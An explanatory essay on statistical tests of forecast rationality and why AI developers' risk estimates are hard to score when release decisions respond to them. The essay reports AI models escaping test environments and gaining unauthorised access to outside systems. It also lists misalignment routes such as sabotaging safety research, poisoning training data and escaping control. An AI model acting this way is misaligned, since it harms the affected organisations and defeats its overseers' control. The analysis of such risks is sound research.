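# Testing AI developers' risk forecasts when release decisions respond to them

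## What do forecast-rationality tests check?

Forecast-rationality tests use statistics to check whether a forecaster's past errors average zero and whether anything the forecaster knew at the time would have predicted them. Economists have used these tests since the 1960s, first on business forecasts of national income and later on central banks' inflation forecasts.

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now make similar forecasts. Before releasing a model, they estimate how likely it is to misbehave or to help someone cause harm, and a high estimate can lead them to delay, restrict or cancel the release. That decision changes the outcome, and the tests compare estimates with outcomes. How much this undermines the tests depends on what they check in the ordinary case, where a forecast doesn't affect what it predicts. Weather is the clearest example.

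### Errors, bias and efficiency

The forecast error is u = y − f, where y is the outcome and f is the forecast, so a positive error means the forecast was too low. Forecasts are unbiased when u averages zero. If the daily highs in some month average 21°C and the forecasts average 19°C, the forecasts have a bias of 2 degrees, and adding 2 degrees to each would remove it.

Unbiased forecasts are not necessarily accurate, as Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969) pointed out in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, the paper from which most of these tests derive. A temperature forecaster who is 8 degrees too high half the time and 8 degrees too low the other half is unbiased, but far less useful than a biased one who is always 1 degree too low.

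Efficiency is a stricter condition, which requires that a forecast's errors be unrelated to anything the forecaster knew when making it. Diebold and Lopez (1995), in *Forecast Evaluation and Combination*, call this unpredictability the key property of an optimal forecast's errors, from which all the others follow. Mincer and Zarnowitz used "efficiency" more narrowly, to mean that the errors are uncorrelated with the forecasts themselves.

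### Why the best forecast has unpredictable errors

The reason lies in a short piece of algebra. Suppose that a forecaster has information I and wants to make the squared error as small as possible on average. For any forecast f,

E[(y − f)² | I] = Var(y | I) + (E[y | I] − f)²

where E[y | I] is the conditional mean, the average outcome given what the forecaster knows, and Var(y | I) is the spread of outcomes around it. The forecaster has no control over the first term on the right. The second is zero when f equals the conditional mean and positive otherwise, so the conditional mean is the best forecast.

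Suppose a cold front has an even chance of arriving tomorrow, and the high will be 10°C if it arrives and 20°C if it does not. The conditional mean is 15°C. The high will not be 15°C, but forecasting 15°C gives a squared error of 25 either way. A forecast of 18°C gives a squared error of 64 if the front arrives and 4 if it does not. The average is 34, which is 25 plus the square of the 3-degree difference between the forecast and the mean.

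If the forecast f is the conditional mean of the outcome given the information I, then the error u averages zero whatever that information is, so E[u | I] = 0. The error is therefore uncorrelated with everything in I, including the forecast itself and the errors of earlier forecasts. If something in I did predict the error, the forecaster could have used it to lower the expected squared error, and f would not have been the best forecast.

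All this assumes that forecasters report means. Suppose there is a 60% chance of no rain and a 40% chance of 10 mm. The mean is 4 mm, but the median and the most likely amount are both zero. Someone who sensibly reports the most likely amount will be 4 mm too low on average. The problem arises in real surveys. Dimitriadis, Patton and Schmidt (2019), in *Testing Forecast Rationality for Measures of Central Tendency*, examined nearly 4,000 answers to a New York Federal Reserve survey on people's future income. They rejected rationality when they treated the answers as means or medians, but not when they treated them as most likely values.

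If an outcome is coded as 1 when an event happens and 0 when it does not, the mean of the outcome equals the event's probability. The same algebra therefore applies to probability forecasts, such as a 30% chance of rain, and to forecasts of quantities, such as a high of 15°C.

### The Mincer-Zarnowitz regression

Mincer and Zarnowitz plotted outcomes against forecasts and fitted a straight line:

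y = a + b·f + e

Here e is the part of the outcome that the line doesn't explain. If f is the conditional mean, outcomes average 10 when the forecast is 10 and 30 when it is 30, so the line has intercept a = 0 and slope b = 1. The standard test checks jointly whether the estimated pair (a, b) is further from (0, 1) than chance alone could plausibly explain.

A forecaster who exaggerates might forecast 10°C on days that average 12, 20 on days that average 20, and 30 on days that average 28. If the three forecasts are equally common, the mean errors of +2, 0 and −2 cancel and the forecasts are unbiased. But the fitted line is y = 4 + 0.8f, so given enough days the joint test rejects a = 0 and b = 1. Replacing each forecast f with 4 + 0.8f corrects the exaggeration. The example also shows that a = 0 and b = 1 is not necessary for unbiasedness, which is why Seong and Lee (2025), in *Are the Bank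 of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?*, describe it as a sufficient condition.

Mincer and Zarnowitz used the regression to divide the mean squared error into three parts:

mean squared error = (mean error)² + (1 − b)²·Var(f) + Var(e)

The first part comes from bias and the second from a wrong slope. A forecaster could remove both by correcting the forecasts along the line, but the third would remain. For the exaggerating forecaster, the first part is zero and the second is 0.2² × 66.7, or about 2.7. If actual temperatures scatter around the line with a variance of 9, the total is about 11.7, and the correction could remove just under a quarter of it.

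When the two economists applied the test to business forecasts for 1953–63, most sets failed. The main cause was bias, above all a tendency to underestimate consumption and gross national product. The slopes were all below 1, most of them only slightly.

### Regressing errors on what the forecaster knew

A forecaster can pass the Mincer-Zarnowitz test and still waste information. The efficiency regression looks for waste directly, by regressing the error on some variable x that the forecaster could see:

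u = c + d·x + residual

An efficient forecaster has c = 0 and d = 0. Suppose a coastal town has a sea wind on one morning in four. On those days the high temperature averages 1.5 degrees below the forecast, and on other days it averages 0.5 degrees above. The errors average zero over the year, and if the forecasts are no higher or lower on windy days, the Mincer-Zarnowitz line looks perfect. Setting x to 1 on sea-wind mornings and 0 otherwise reveals the problem, with c = 0.5 and d = −2.

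Most of the standard tests are versions of this regression, and Rossi and Sekhposyan (2014) present them as one family in *Forecast Rationality Tests in the Presence of Instabilities*. With only a constant on the right-hand side, the regression tests for bias. Adding the forecast gives another form of the Mincer-Zarnowitz test, and including the previous error tests whether errors repeat.

The choice of x limits what anyone can conclude from the test. It must be something the forecaster knew when issuing the forecast. The afternoon's cloud cover will predict the error in a forecast issued at dawn, but the forecaster could not have used it. Passing the test with one variable also doesn't show that the forecast would pass with others. As Diebold and Lopez note, nobody can test efficiency with respect to everything a forecaster knew, only with respect to larger and larger parts of it.

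Timing complicates these tests in two more ways. First, three-day-ahead forecasts made on Monday and Tuesday can both miss the same storm, so their errors may be correlated even if the forecasts are efficient. Diebold and Lopez show that the errors of efficient forecasts made k days ahead should be uncorrelated if the forecasts were made k or more days apart. Second, faults can cancel out over time. Forecasts that are 2 degrees too low all summer and 2 degrees too high all winter pass a bias test over the whole year. Rossi and Sekhposyan therefore repeat the tests in a moving window. Each window holds fewer forecasts, so the test may have less power (a smaller chance of detecting faults) when the faults are steady.

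### The revision test

A weather service might forecast Saturday's rain on Wednesday, then update the forecast on Thursday and Friday. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, devised a test for such sequences. If each forecast uses all the information available at the time, only new information can change it, and new information is by definition unpredictable. The revisions should then average zero and be uncorrelated with earlier revisions.

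Suppose that on Wednesday the chance of rain on Saturday is 40%. On Thursday the charts will show either an approaching front, which raises the chance to 60%, or no front, which lowers it to 20%. The two are equally likely, so the average revision is zero. A forecaster who reacts slowly moves only halfway on Thursday, to 50% or 30%, and the rest of the way on Friday. The revisions still average zero, but an observer who saw a 10-point rise on Thursday could have predicted another on Friday. Nordhaus found a positive correlation between successive revisions in 50 of 51 tests on macroeconomic, energy-consumption and oil-price forecasts, as one would expect if forecasters absorb news too slowly.

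A sequence is a martingale if its expected next value always equals its present value. When the probabilities forecast for an event form a martingale that starts at p and ends at 0 or 1, the squared revisions should add up to p(1 − p) on average. *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts* (2021) uses this known volatility as part of the standard for evolving forecasts. The expected total for the Saturday forecast is 0.24, with 0.04 from the move to 60% or 20% and an average of 0.20 from the final step to rain or no rain.

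The test needs only the forecasts, not the outcomes, which is both its attraction and its weakness. A forecaster who gives every Saturday a 90% chance of rain and never changes the figure would pass, however often it rains. Wilkinson and Ferro (2026), in *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales*, prove that a sequence is calibrated only if it is a martingale and its last forecast also agrees with how often the event occurs. They add that one can inspect whether revisions have zero mean and are uncorrelated, but a formal test of this needs further assumptions about the revisions. Their own method avoids these assumptions. Clements (1997), in *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts*, showed that pooling many events gives more power when there are only a few forecasts of each event.

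### Calibration and the Brier score

Probability forecasts are calibrated when events given a probability of 10% happen about 10% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. A single forecast can't be judged this way. If rain falls on 31 of the 100 days to which a forecaster gave a 30% chance, the forecaster is well calibrated at 30%. Meteorologists call a plot of observed frequency against stated probability a reliability diagram. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (Dimitriadis and Puke, 2026) describes the Mincer-Zarnowitz regression as essentially a linear version of this diagram.

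The Brier score is the usual measure of accuracy for probabilities. It is the average of (f − y)², where f is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, added up the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain" separately, which doubles the score and gives a scale from 0 to 2. Ten real forecasts in the paper scored 0.19 on that scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who had said 30% every time would have scored 0.42. On the modern scale, these scores are 0.095 and 0.21.

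Brier wanted a score that gave forecasters no incentive to misstate their beliefs, and the conditional-mean algebra shows why his score, where lower is better, meets that goal. Someone who believes the chance of rain is 30% expects a score of 0.21 from reporting 30%, 0.25 from reporting 10%, and 0.30 from reporting 0%.

The score can also serve as a test. *Evaluating probability forecasts* (2011) describes a test that Spiegelhalter proposed in 1986. It compares the actual score with the score expected if every stated probability were correct. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on each of 20 days, and it rains on 12 of them. The actual score is 0.33 and the expected score is 0.21, a gap of nearly three standard deviations.

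Some tests of ordinary forecasts do not work for probabilities. For short records of ordinary forecasts, Diebold and Lopez describe the sign test, which counts positive errors and compares the count with the number of heads expected from a fair coin. Nine or more positive errors out of ten would have about a 1% chance, as would nine or more negative errors. But suppose an ideal forecaster says 10% on days when the chance of rain really is 10%. Nine times in ten the day will be dry, which counts as a small negative error, so the sign test would reject these forecasts even though they are correct.

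Calibration and accuracy can also part company. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every day is perfectly calibrated, scores 0.21 and tells nobody when to carry an umbrella. A second forecaster says 0% on half the days, when it rains 10% of the time, and 60% on the other half, when it rains 50% of the time. This forecaster is miscalibrated, with a Mincer-Zarnowitz slope of about 0.67, yet scores 0.18. Dimitriadis and Puke explain such cases by splitting the score:

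score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Discrimination is the ability to tell rainy days from dry ones, and uncertainty is the score of the best constant forecast. For the second forecaster, the sum is 0.01 − 0.04 + 0.21 = 0.18. In one study's data on the volatility of US stock-index futures from 2008 to 2022, the more accurate of two models decisively failed the Mincer-Zarnowitz test, while the less accurate one easily passed.

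### The assumption the tests share

The algebra for the conditional mean assumes that the forecast f does not change the average outcome E[y | I] or the spread Var(y | I). This is true of weather, which *Forecasting with Feedback* (Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu, 2026) uses as its example of forecasting without feedback. People may go hiking, irrigate fields or evacuate a coast because of a forecast, but the weather stays the same. Every test described above depends on this assumption. Even the revision test, which needs no outcomes, assumes that Wednesday's forecast does not change Saturday's chance of rain.

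Whether the assumption holds depends on the specific outcome being tested, not the general subject of the forecast. A forecast of overnight frost satisfies it because the forecast can't change the weather, but a forecast of frost damage to an orchard may not, since a grower who believes it will light heaters and prevent the damage that would have proved the forecast right.

Economists have usually read a failed test in one of two ways. According to Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu, one long tradition takes it as a sign of irrationality, in that the forecaster had information and misused it. The other takes it as a sign of asymmetric loss, in that the forecaster considers errors in one direction worse and deliberately skews the forecast the other way. Lee and Wang (2025) take this second approach in *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality with Many Moments*, defining rationality relative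 to the forecaster's own loss function. Both readings assume that the forecast did not affect the outcome. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu want researchers either to state that assumption openly, where it is reasonable, or to work out the effects of feedback from forecast to outcome.

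## What risks do AI developers estimate, and how do the estimates affect release?

An estimate of AI risk is like a forecast of frost damage, because people who read it can act to change the harm. This is called policy feedback, in which a forecast changes a decision that then changes the outcome. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rejects the comparison of AI to a roll of the dice with a fixed probability of disaster, because developers' choices alter the size of the risk.

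When release decisions respond to risk forecasts, a statement about risk can mean two things. A conditional forecast gives the risk if the developer releases the model in a stated way with stated safeguards. An unconditional forecast gives the risk after allowing for what the forecaster expects the developer to do. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of enabling a serious cyberattack if its developer releases it and no chance otherwise, and the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance of release. The conditional forecast is 20% and the unconditional forecast is 10%.

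Of the estimates developers publish, rates of misbehaviour are the easiest to test, forecasts of when a model will reach a given level of ability are harder, and verbal ratings of catastrophic risk are the hardest.

### Rates of misbehaviour

A rate forecast is a prediction of how often a model will do a specific thing, such as deceive a user, per thousand or per million uses. OpenAI has made such forecasts before releasing models and compared them with what happened afterwards. The forecast applies to the released model with its normal safeguards, and a popular model can get enough use within weeks to check it. Outsiders see only the forecasts and usage data that the company publishes.

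A test score becomes a forecast of this kind only when someone uses it to predict how often a behaviour will occur in ordinary use. If a model misbehaves in 3% of scenarios that researchers designed to provoke misbehaviour, that doesn't mean it will misbehave in 3% of customers' conversations. Most behaviours that occur often enough to be counted could not cause a catastrophe.

### When will a model cross a threshold?

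A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's policy calls for a response. Safeguards have little effect on when a model reaches the threshold, and the developer can test for it without releasing the model. Release decisions therefore distort forecasts of when a model will reach a threshold less than they distort forecasts of harm, although a developer that slows its research in response to a forecast will also delay reaching the threshold.

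Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), under the version that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects improvement in its models' capabilities at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to AI research, and automated research is a plausible cause. In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Nobody could score that forecast because it gives no probability or date.

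It is also hard to establish whether the event has happened. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, studied the question for months with access to Anthropic's private data. It estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range of that estimate as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. A threshold of two is in the middle of that range. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Outsiders can't easily check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's evaluators found most informative, according to their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

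Some of Anthropic's other forecasts have clear deadlines. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a February 2026 goal to develop, by January 1, 2027, an internal method for finding ways around its chemical and biological safeguards that was at least as good as all the participants in its public bug bounty combined. Anthropic stated "moderate confidence" that it would meet the goal, and finished on October 6. But Anthropic was also doing the work, so it could make the forecast come true by trying harder.

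### Verbal ratings of catastrophic risk

The estimates that matter most are the least precise. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 was the first under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that governs how it handles dangerous capabilities. The company planned to issue a new report every three to six months. The February report covers all of Anthropic's models, including any that only its staff use, and rates four dangers:

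| Danger | Rating in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models with access to important systems | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research that speeds up technical fields dangerously | Very low |
| Known types of chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

The executive summary gives no probability for any of these phrases and no date by which the harm would have to occur. The figure given for the sabotage threat describes its size. Anthropic prioritises forms of sabotage that could increase the likelihood of a global catastrophe by a relative 50% or more, such as from 1% to 1.5% or from 10% to 15%.

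The ratings take existing safeguards into account, so they are closest to conditional forecasts. Their accuracy depends on the safeguards working as described, but The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic's biological-weapons filters did not run on some contractors' conversations for eleven months.

Anthropic also assesses each danger in two ways. The "marginal" risk is what its systems add to the risk from other developers' systems. The "absolute" risk is what the whole industry would impose if every developer had models and practices similar to Anthropic's. Observers can't measure either one, because the marginal risk depends on what would happen without Anthropic's models and the absolute risk describes a hypothetical industry.

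### The move from "very low" to "low"

Ratings of the risk from misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what a model's developers intended, have risen since 2025. In a pilot report on the models deployed as of summer 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) rated the risk as very low but not fully negligible. In April 2026, Anthropic rated the risk for Claude Mythos Preview as very low but higher than for previous models, so "very low" now covered more than one level of risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 raised the rating to "low".

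These ratings rose over time, but Nordhaus's revision test can't show whether the rise was predictable in a way that reveals a fault, because the test compares successive forecasts of one event. Each Anthropic rating concerns a different set of models, so the ratings may have risen because newer models are more dangerous.

The stated reason for the change was a series of cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. After OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, Anthropic searched its own records. It found that Claude models had reached the internet during security tests and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our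 cybersecurity evaluations*.

According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the argument in the August report supports a rating of "very low", but Anthropic chose "low" out of caution because its uncertainty had grown. The standard tests assume that forecasters report the mean. Greater uncertainty can raise the mean, for instance if severe outcomes become more plausible, but raising the rating further out of caution would make it deliberately too high on average.

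The August report covers models as of July 15, but Anthropic began its search for incidents only after July 21 and published the report on August 14. An efficiency test that used July 15 as the forecast date would therefore leave out the information that changed the rating.

### How Anthropic breaks the risk down

The August report defines the risk from misalignment as an expected amount of harm: the total catastrophic harm, on average, that safeguards fail to prevent. It divides naturally arising misalignment into three types and factors the risk from each:

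risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × fraction of harm that safeguards miss

"Pervasive" misalignment would show up across a wide range of situations, and "context-dependent" misalignment only in particular ones. The report grades most of the factors in words:

| Type of misalignment | Does it occur? | Expected harm | Will safeguards prevent the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
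| Known | Yes, already observed | Low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely | No separate grade | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | No separate grade | Low | Likely |

Anthropic then adds the risk from misalignment that someone causes deliberately, which it also calls low. It argues that its list of eight ways misalignment could cause a catastrophe is sufficient. The eight include sabotaging safety research, planting flaws in code, poisoning the training data of later models and escaping the company's control.

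Breaking a risk down this way shows where people disagree, but it doesn't produce a testable number. If each verbal grade could stand for any value within a tenfold range, the product of three such factors could lie anywhere within a thousandfold range. Adding risks creates a different problem, because a total can't be smaller than any of its parts. Mowshowitz points out that if engineered misalignment is rated "low", the overall risk can't be "very low".

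Mowshowitz accepts the equation as true by definition but sees no way to calculate the expected harm from individual computations. His more serious objection is to the argument that, because models lack strong covert abilities, Anthropic would probably notice if they were misbehaving badly. Much of the case depends on this argument, but Anthropic noticed the cybersecurity incidents only when it went back through its records. The incidents don't show that the models can hide their intentions, but they do make the absence of observed misbehavior weaker evidence that none occurred.

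### What METR's reviewers concluded

METR has reviewed several of these assessments and has generally agreed with the ratings more than with the reasoning. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's February rating for automated research but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample and wording, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had considered only the evidence in Anthropic's report.

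METR changed its mind because of evidence that arrived after release. Claude Opus 4.6 had been public for months, METR had tested it, and nobody had reported that it was automating a key field of research. METR had also relied on evidence from after release in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. It would have been less confident without several weeks of public use free of major incidents (METR, 2026). If Anthropic had kept the model in-house, METR would have lacked much of this evidence. Release decisions therefore affect what evidence is available about a model as well as the harm it does.

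The August report received two reviews. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions in response to its comments. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026) was based on much wider access. The reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

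A second opinion of this kind can expose weak reasoning, but it can't replace checking the forecast against what happens, because two forecasters who agree that a risk is low may both be wrong.

### Rules that connect estimates to decisions

A reaction rule describes how the release decision depends on the reported risk. The simplest rule would be a cut-off, such as withholding any model whose estimated risk exceeds 1%. Companies' published frameworks are less mechanical, and most call for added safeguards before they call for withholding a model.

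The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Before release, a model with "High" capability in one of these areas needs safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. A model with "Critical" capability needs them during development as well. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides.

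The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels". When a model reaches one, the company must prepare a safety case, which is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and a governance body must approve the safety case before an external launch. For levels that concern machine-learning research, the company also applies this process to large-scale internal use.

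Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed it to holding back a model if the required safeguards weren't ready. Version 3, adopted in February 2026, dropped that commitment and put more weight on published risk reports and a comparison of risks with benefits. In its February report, the company concluded that its development and deployment so far "pass a societal cost-benefit test". Axios reported that Anthropic did not broadly slow development when it raised the misalignment rating in August.

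Axios also reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of a model called Astra because the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. A company that delays releases for this reason is basing its decision on the upper end of the plausible range of risk. If two models had the same average estimated risk, it might delay only the one it understood less well. A study of how estimates affect releases would therefore need to record uncertainty as well as the central estimate.

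Developers' written rules may not predict their decisions. Mowshowitz expects a leading developer to revise or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act if a model is plainly dangerous but technically below it. Anthropic changed its thresholds for automated research and novel weapons between the February and August reports, so forecasts of "crossing the threshold" made before and after the change refer to different events.

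If developers wrote down risk estimates only when they were already worried, anyone assessing their record would see a skewed sample of forecasts. One of Anthropic's earlier commitments partly avoids this problem. Anthropic had committed to writing a sabotage report for every frontier model more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so that it would not have to judge subjectively which models were capable enough to need one.

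### Does the law require developers to record forecasts?

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Companies that sign it must sort serious risks into tiers and estimate when they expect to have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. They submit these estimates to the EU's AI Office as part of their safety framework, but the public may see only a summary of the framework. Signatories must also estimate the probability and severity of harm, but they may use words instead of numbers.

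California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. The law does not require a numerical probability. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Anthropic uses the term more loosely in its risk reports and addresses the statutory definition in separate documents, so the two sets of assessments may cover different events.

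New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. Under the amendments agreed when Governor Kathy Hochul signed it, its duties largely follow California's, and neither law requires a numerical forecast. Both states require developers to report serious safety incidents, within 72 hours in New York and generally within 15 days in California. Those reports could supply outcomes for testing developers' forecasts, but a test also needs forecasts recorded beforehand that are specific enough to be proved wrong.

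### Models that stay inside the company

Even if a developer withholds a model from outside users, its staff and automated agents may still use it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study of the risks from this internal use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Most of the eight routes to catastrophe in Anthropic's misalignment analysis, including poisoning training data and sabotaging safety research, could begin inside the company.

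The August report describes an unreleased system, Model 2, that Anthropic was using heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. Anthropic judged it somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, the company's strongest released model at the time. Mowshowitz reports that Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3% on an internal measure of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic was less confident in its assessment than in earlier reports because its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered improvements in ability.

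Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2 externally. It told Axios that Model 2 was one of the exploratory models it routinely trains without intending to release them, and it did not cite danger as the reason. Mowshowitz guesses at several explanations, including specialisation for internal work and concern about harm. A researcher who counted Model 2 as a case of a developer heeding a high risk estimate would be assuming the link between estimate and decision that the study was meant to measure.

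## Why can an accurate forecaster fail these tests and a poor one pass?

When a developer withholds a dangerous model, it prevents the incident that would have supported its risk estimate. An example with known risks and a fixed rule for how release decisions respond to forecasts shows how badly this can distort the results of the standard tests.

### An accurate forecaster who fails

Every number in this example is invented. A developer has 100 candidate models. If it released them all with its standard safeguards, 40 would each have a 2% chance of causing a serious incident, 40 would have a 10% chance and 20 would have a 40% chance. The developer can't tell which is which, so it relies on a forecaster. It releases models reported at 2% with only the standard safeguards, releases models reported at 10% with extra safeguards that halve their risk, and withholds models reported at 40%. For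 simplicity, a withheld model causes no incidents, even inside the company.

Suppose the forecaster reports every risk correctly:

| Reported risk | Models | Decision | Expected incidents with standard safeguards | Expected incidents after the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 40 | Release | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 10% | 40 | Release with extra safeguards | 4 | 2 |
| 40% | 20 | Withhold | 8 | 0 |
| All | 100 | | 12.8 | 2.8 |

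The forecasts average 12.8% and the realised rate averages 2.8%, a mean error of −10 percentage points. On a bias test, the forecaster would appear to exaggerate risk more than fourfold.

The Mincer-Zarnowitz regression looks even worse. Its slope is the covariance of forecasts and outcomes divided by the variance of the forecasts. With the percentages written as decimals, the steps are:

mean of f × y = 0.4(0.02 × 0.02) + 0.4(0.10 × 0.05) + 0.2(0.40 × 0) = 0.00216

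covariance = 0.00216 − (0.128 × 0.028) = −0.00142

variance of f = 0.4(0.02²) + 0.4(0.10²) + 0.2(0.40²) − 0.128² = 0.01978

slope = −0.00142 ÷ 0.01978 ≈ −0.07

The intercept is about 0.037. The slope should be 1 but is negative, meaning that incidents became slightly rarer as the reported risk rose, as if the forecaster had ranked the models backwards. These are expected values, and the results for any single batch of 100 models would scatter around them.

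Replacing each forecast with the value on the fitted line corrected the weather forecaster's exaggeration. Here, the same correction would change 2% to 3.6%, 10% to 3.0% and 40% to 0.8%, so the most dangerous models would have the lowest estimates. If the developer released every model with a corrected estimate below 10% without changes, it should expect 12.8 incidents instead of 2.8.

### A poor forecaster who passes

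Suppose a second forecaster mistakes the 40% models for 10% models. The developer adds extra safeguards to all 60 models reported at 10% and releases them. The 40 models that had a 10% risk now have a 5% risk and should produce 2 incidents. The 20 that had a 40% risk now have a 20% risk and should produce 4. That makes 6 incidents among 60 models, or 10%, which is what the forecaster reported.

The other 40 models have a reported risk of 2% and a realised rate of 2%. Both points lie on the ideal line, so the intercept is 0 and the slope is 1. The forecasts and outcomes both average 6.8%. This forecaster is unbiased and perfectly calibrated, but expected incidents have risen from 2.8 to 6.8.

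The extra safeguards offset the forecaster's error. The 60 models had an average risk of 20% with standard safeguards. The forecaster put it at 10%, and the extra safeguards then reduced it to 10%. If they had cut the risk by only a quarter, the realised rate would have been 15%, and a large enough sample would have revealed the mistake. The two effects cancel exactly only by coincidence, but any safeguard that works will hide some understatement of the risks it was added to control.

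The Brier score is little better at telling the two forecasters apart. The accurate forecaster scores about 0.060 and the poor one about 0.062, even though the poor one's forecasts lead to more than twice as many incidents. Once developers have acted on the accurate forecaster's warnings, a constant forecast of 2.8% would score 0.027, so the accurate forecaster looks much worse than a constant forecast. The poor forecaster narrowly beats the equivalent constant forecast of 6.8%, which scores 0.063.

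An efficiency regression could catch the poor forecaster if the information available at the time included a warning sign, such as a high score on a hacking test. Among the models reported at 10%, the misjudged ones would have incidents 20% of the time and the others 5%. But if the forecaster had no information that separated the two groups, the forecasts would pass the regression test too.

### Withheld models have no outcome to test

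Three problems affect the accurate forecaster's record. The largest comes from the withheld models, which account for 8 of the 10 points of average error. Nobody observes what these models would have done after release. If an evaluator records them as "no incident", a correct forecast of 40% counts as a large overestimate. The record would look the same if the true risk had been 1%, so the evaluator can't use it to tell a justified warning from a false alarm.

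The evaluator could treat these outcomes as missing and test only the 80 released models. Their forecasts average 6% and their realised rate is 3.5%. The realised rate is 2% for models with a 2% forecast and 5% for those with a 10% forecast, so the slope is 3 ÷ 8, or 0.375. This is closer to 1, but the accurate forecaster still fails because of the added safeguards.

In this example, leaving out the withheld models doesn't itself distort the slope, because the release decision depends only on the reported risk. In practice, the release committee may know something the forecaster doesn't. Suppose that half the models reported at 10% really have a 4% risk and half have a 16% risk, so the forecast is correct on average. If the committee recognises and withholds the riskier half, and releases the rest without extra safeguards, only 4% of the released models will cause incidents. The forecaster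 will seem to have overestimated the risk by a factor of 2.5.

### Safeguards change the outcomes of released models

The other 2 points of average error come from the models that the developer released with extra safeguards. These models have outcomes, but the safeguards prevented half the incidents the forecaster expected. An evaluator who knew this could double the observed rate to recover the original 10%. But the effect of a safeguard is usually uncertain, and the incident count alone can't show whether an observed rate of 5% came from a 10% risk that the safeguard halved or a 5% risk that it didn't change.

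### The forecast and the outcome may describe different things

The forecaster estimated the risk with standard safeguards, while the evaluator counted incidents under whatever action the developer took. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu note that a conditional forecast is naturally biased when the decision-maker takes a different action from the one the forecast assumed.

This mismatch can arise without any policy feedback. Suppose the developer ignores the forecasts, adds the extra safeguards to all 100 models and releases every one. Models with forecasts of 2%, 10% and 40% would then have realised rates of 1%, 5% and 20%, giving a slope of 0.5.

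Asking for unconditional forecasts wouldn't fix the mismatch either. Under the original reaction rule, the realised rates are 2%, 5% and 0%, so unconditional forecasts with those values would fit perfectly. But a developer that saw "0%" beside its most dangerous models might release them, even though the forecast is correct only because someone already knows they are dangerous. Forecasters face a further problem when they try to anticipate a decision they can't predict exactly, even if they want only to minimise their own errors.

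### Doctors face the same problem

Medical researchers have had this problem with models that predict which patients will deteriorate. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. If doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, the blood pressure may never fall, and the model will seem to have overestimated the risk.

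Lenert, Matheny and Walsh concluded in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* (2019) that the more effective a model and the treatments it prompts are, the faster the model will appear to degrade.

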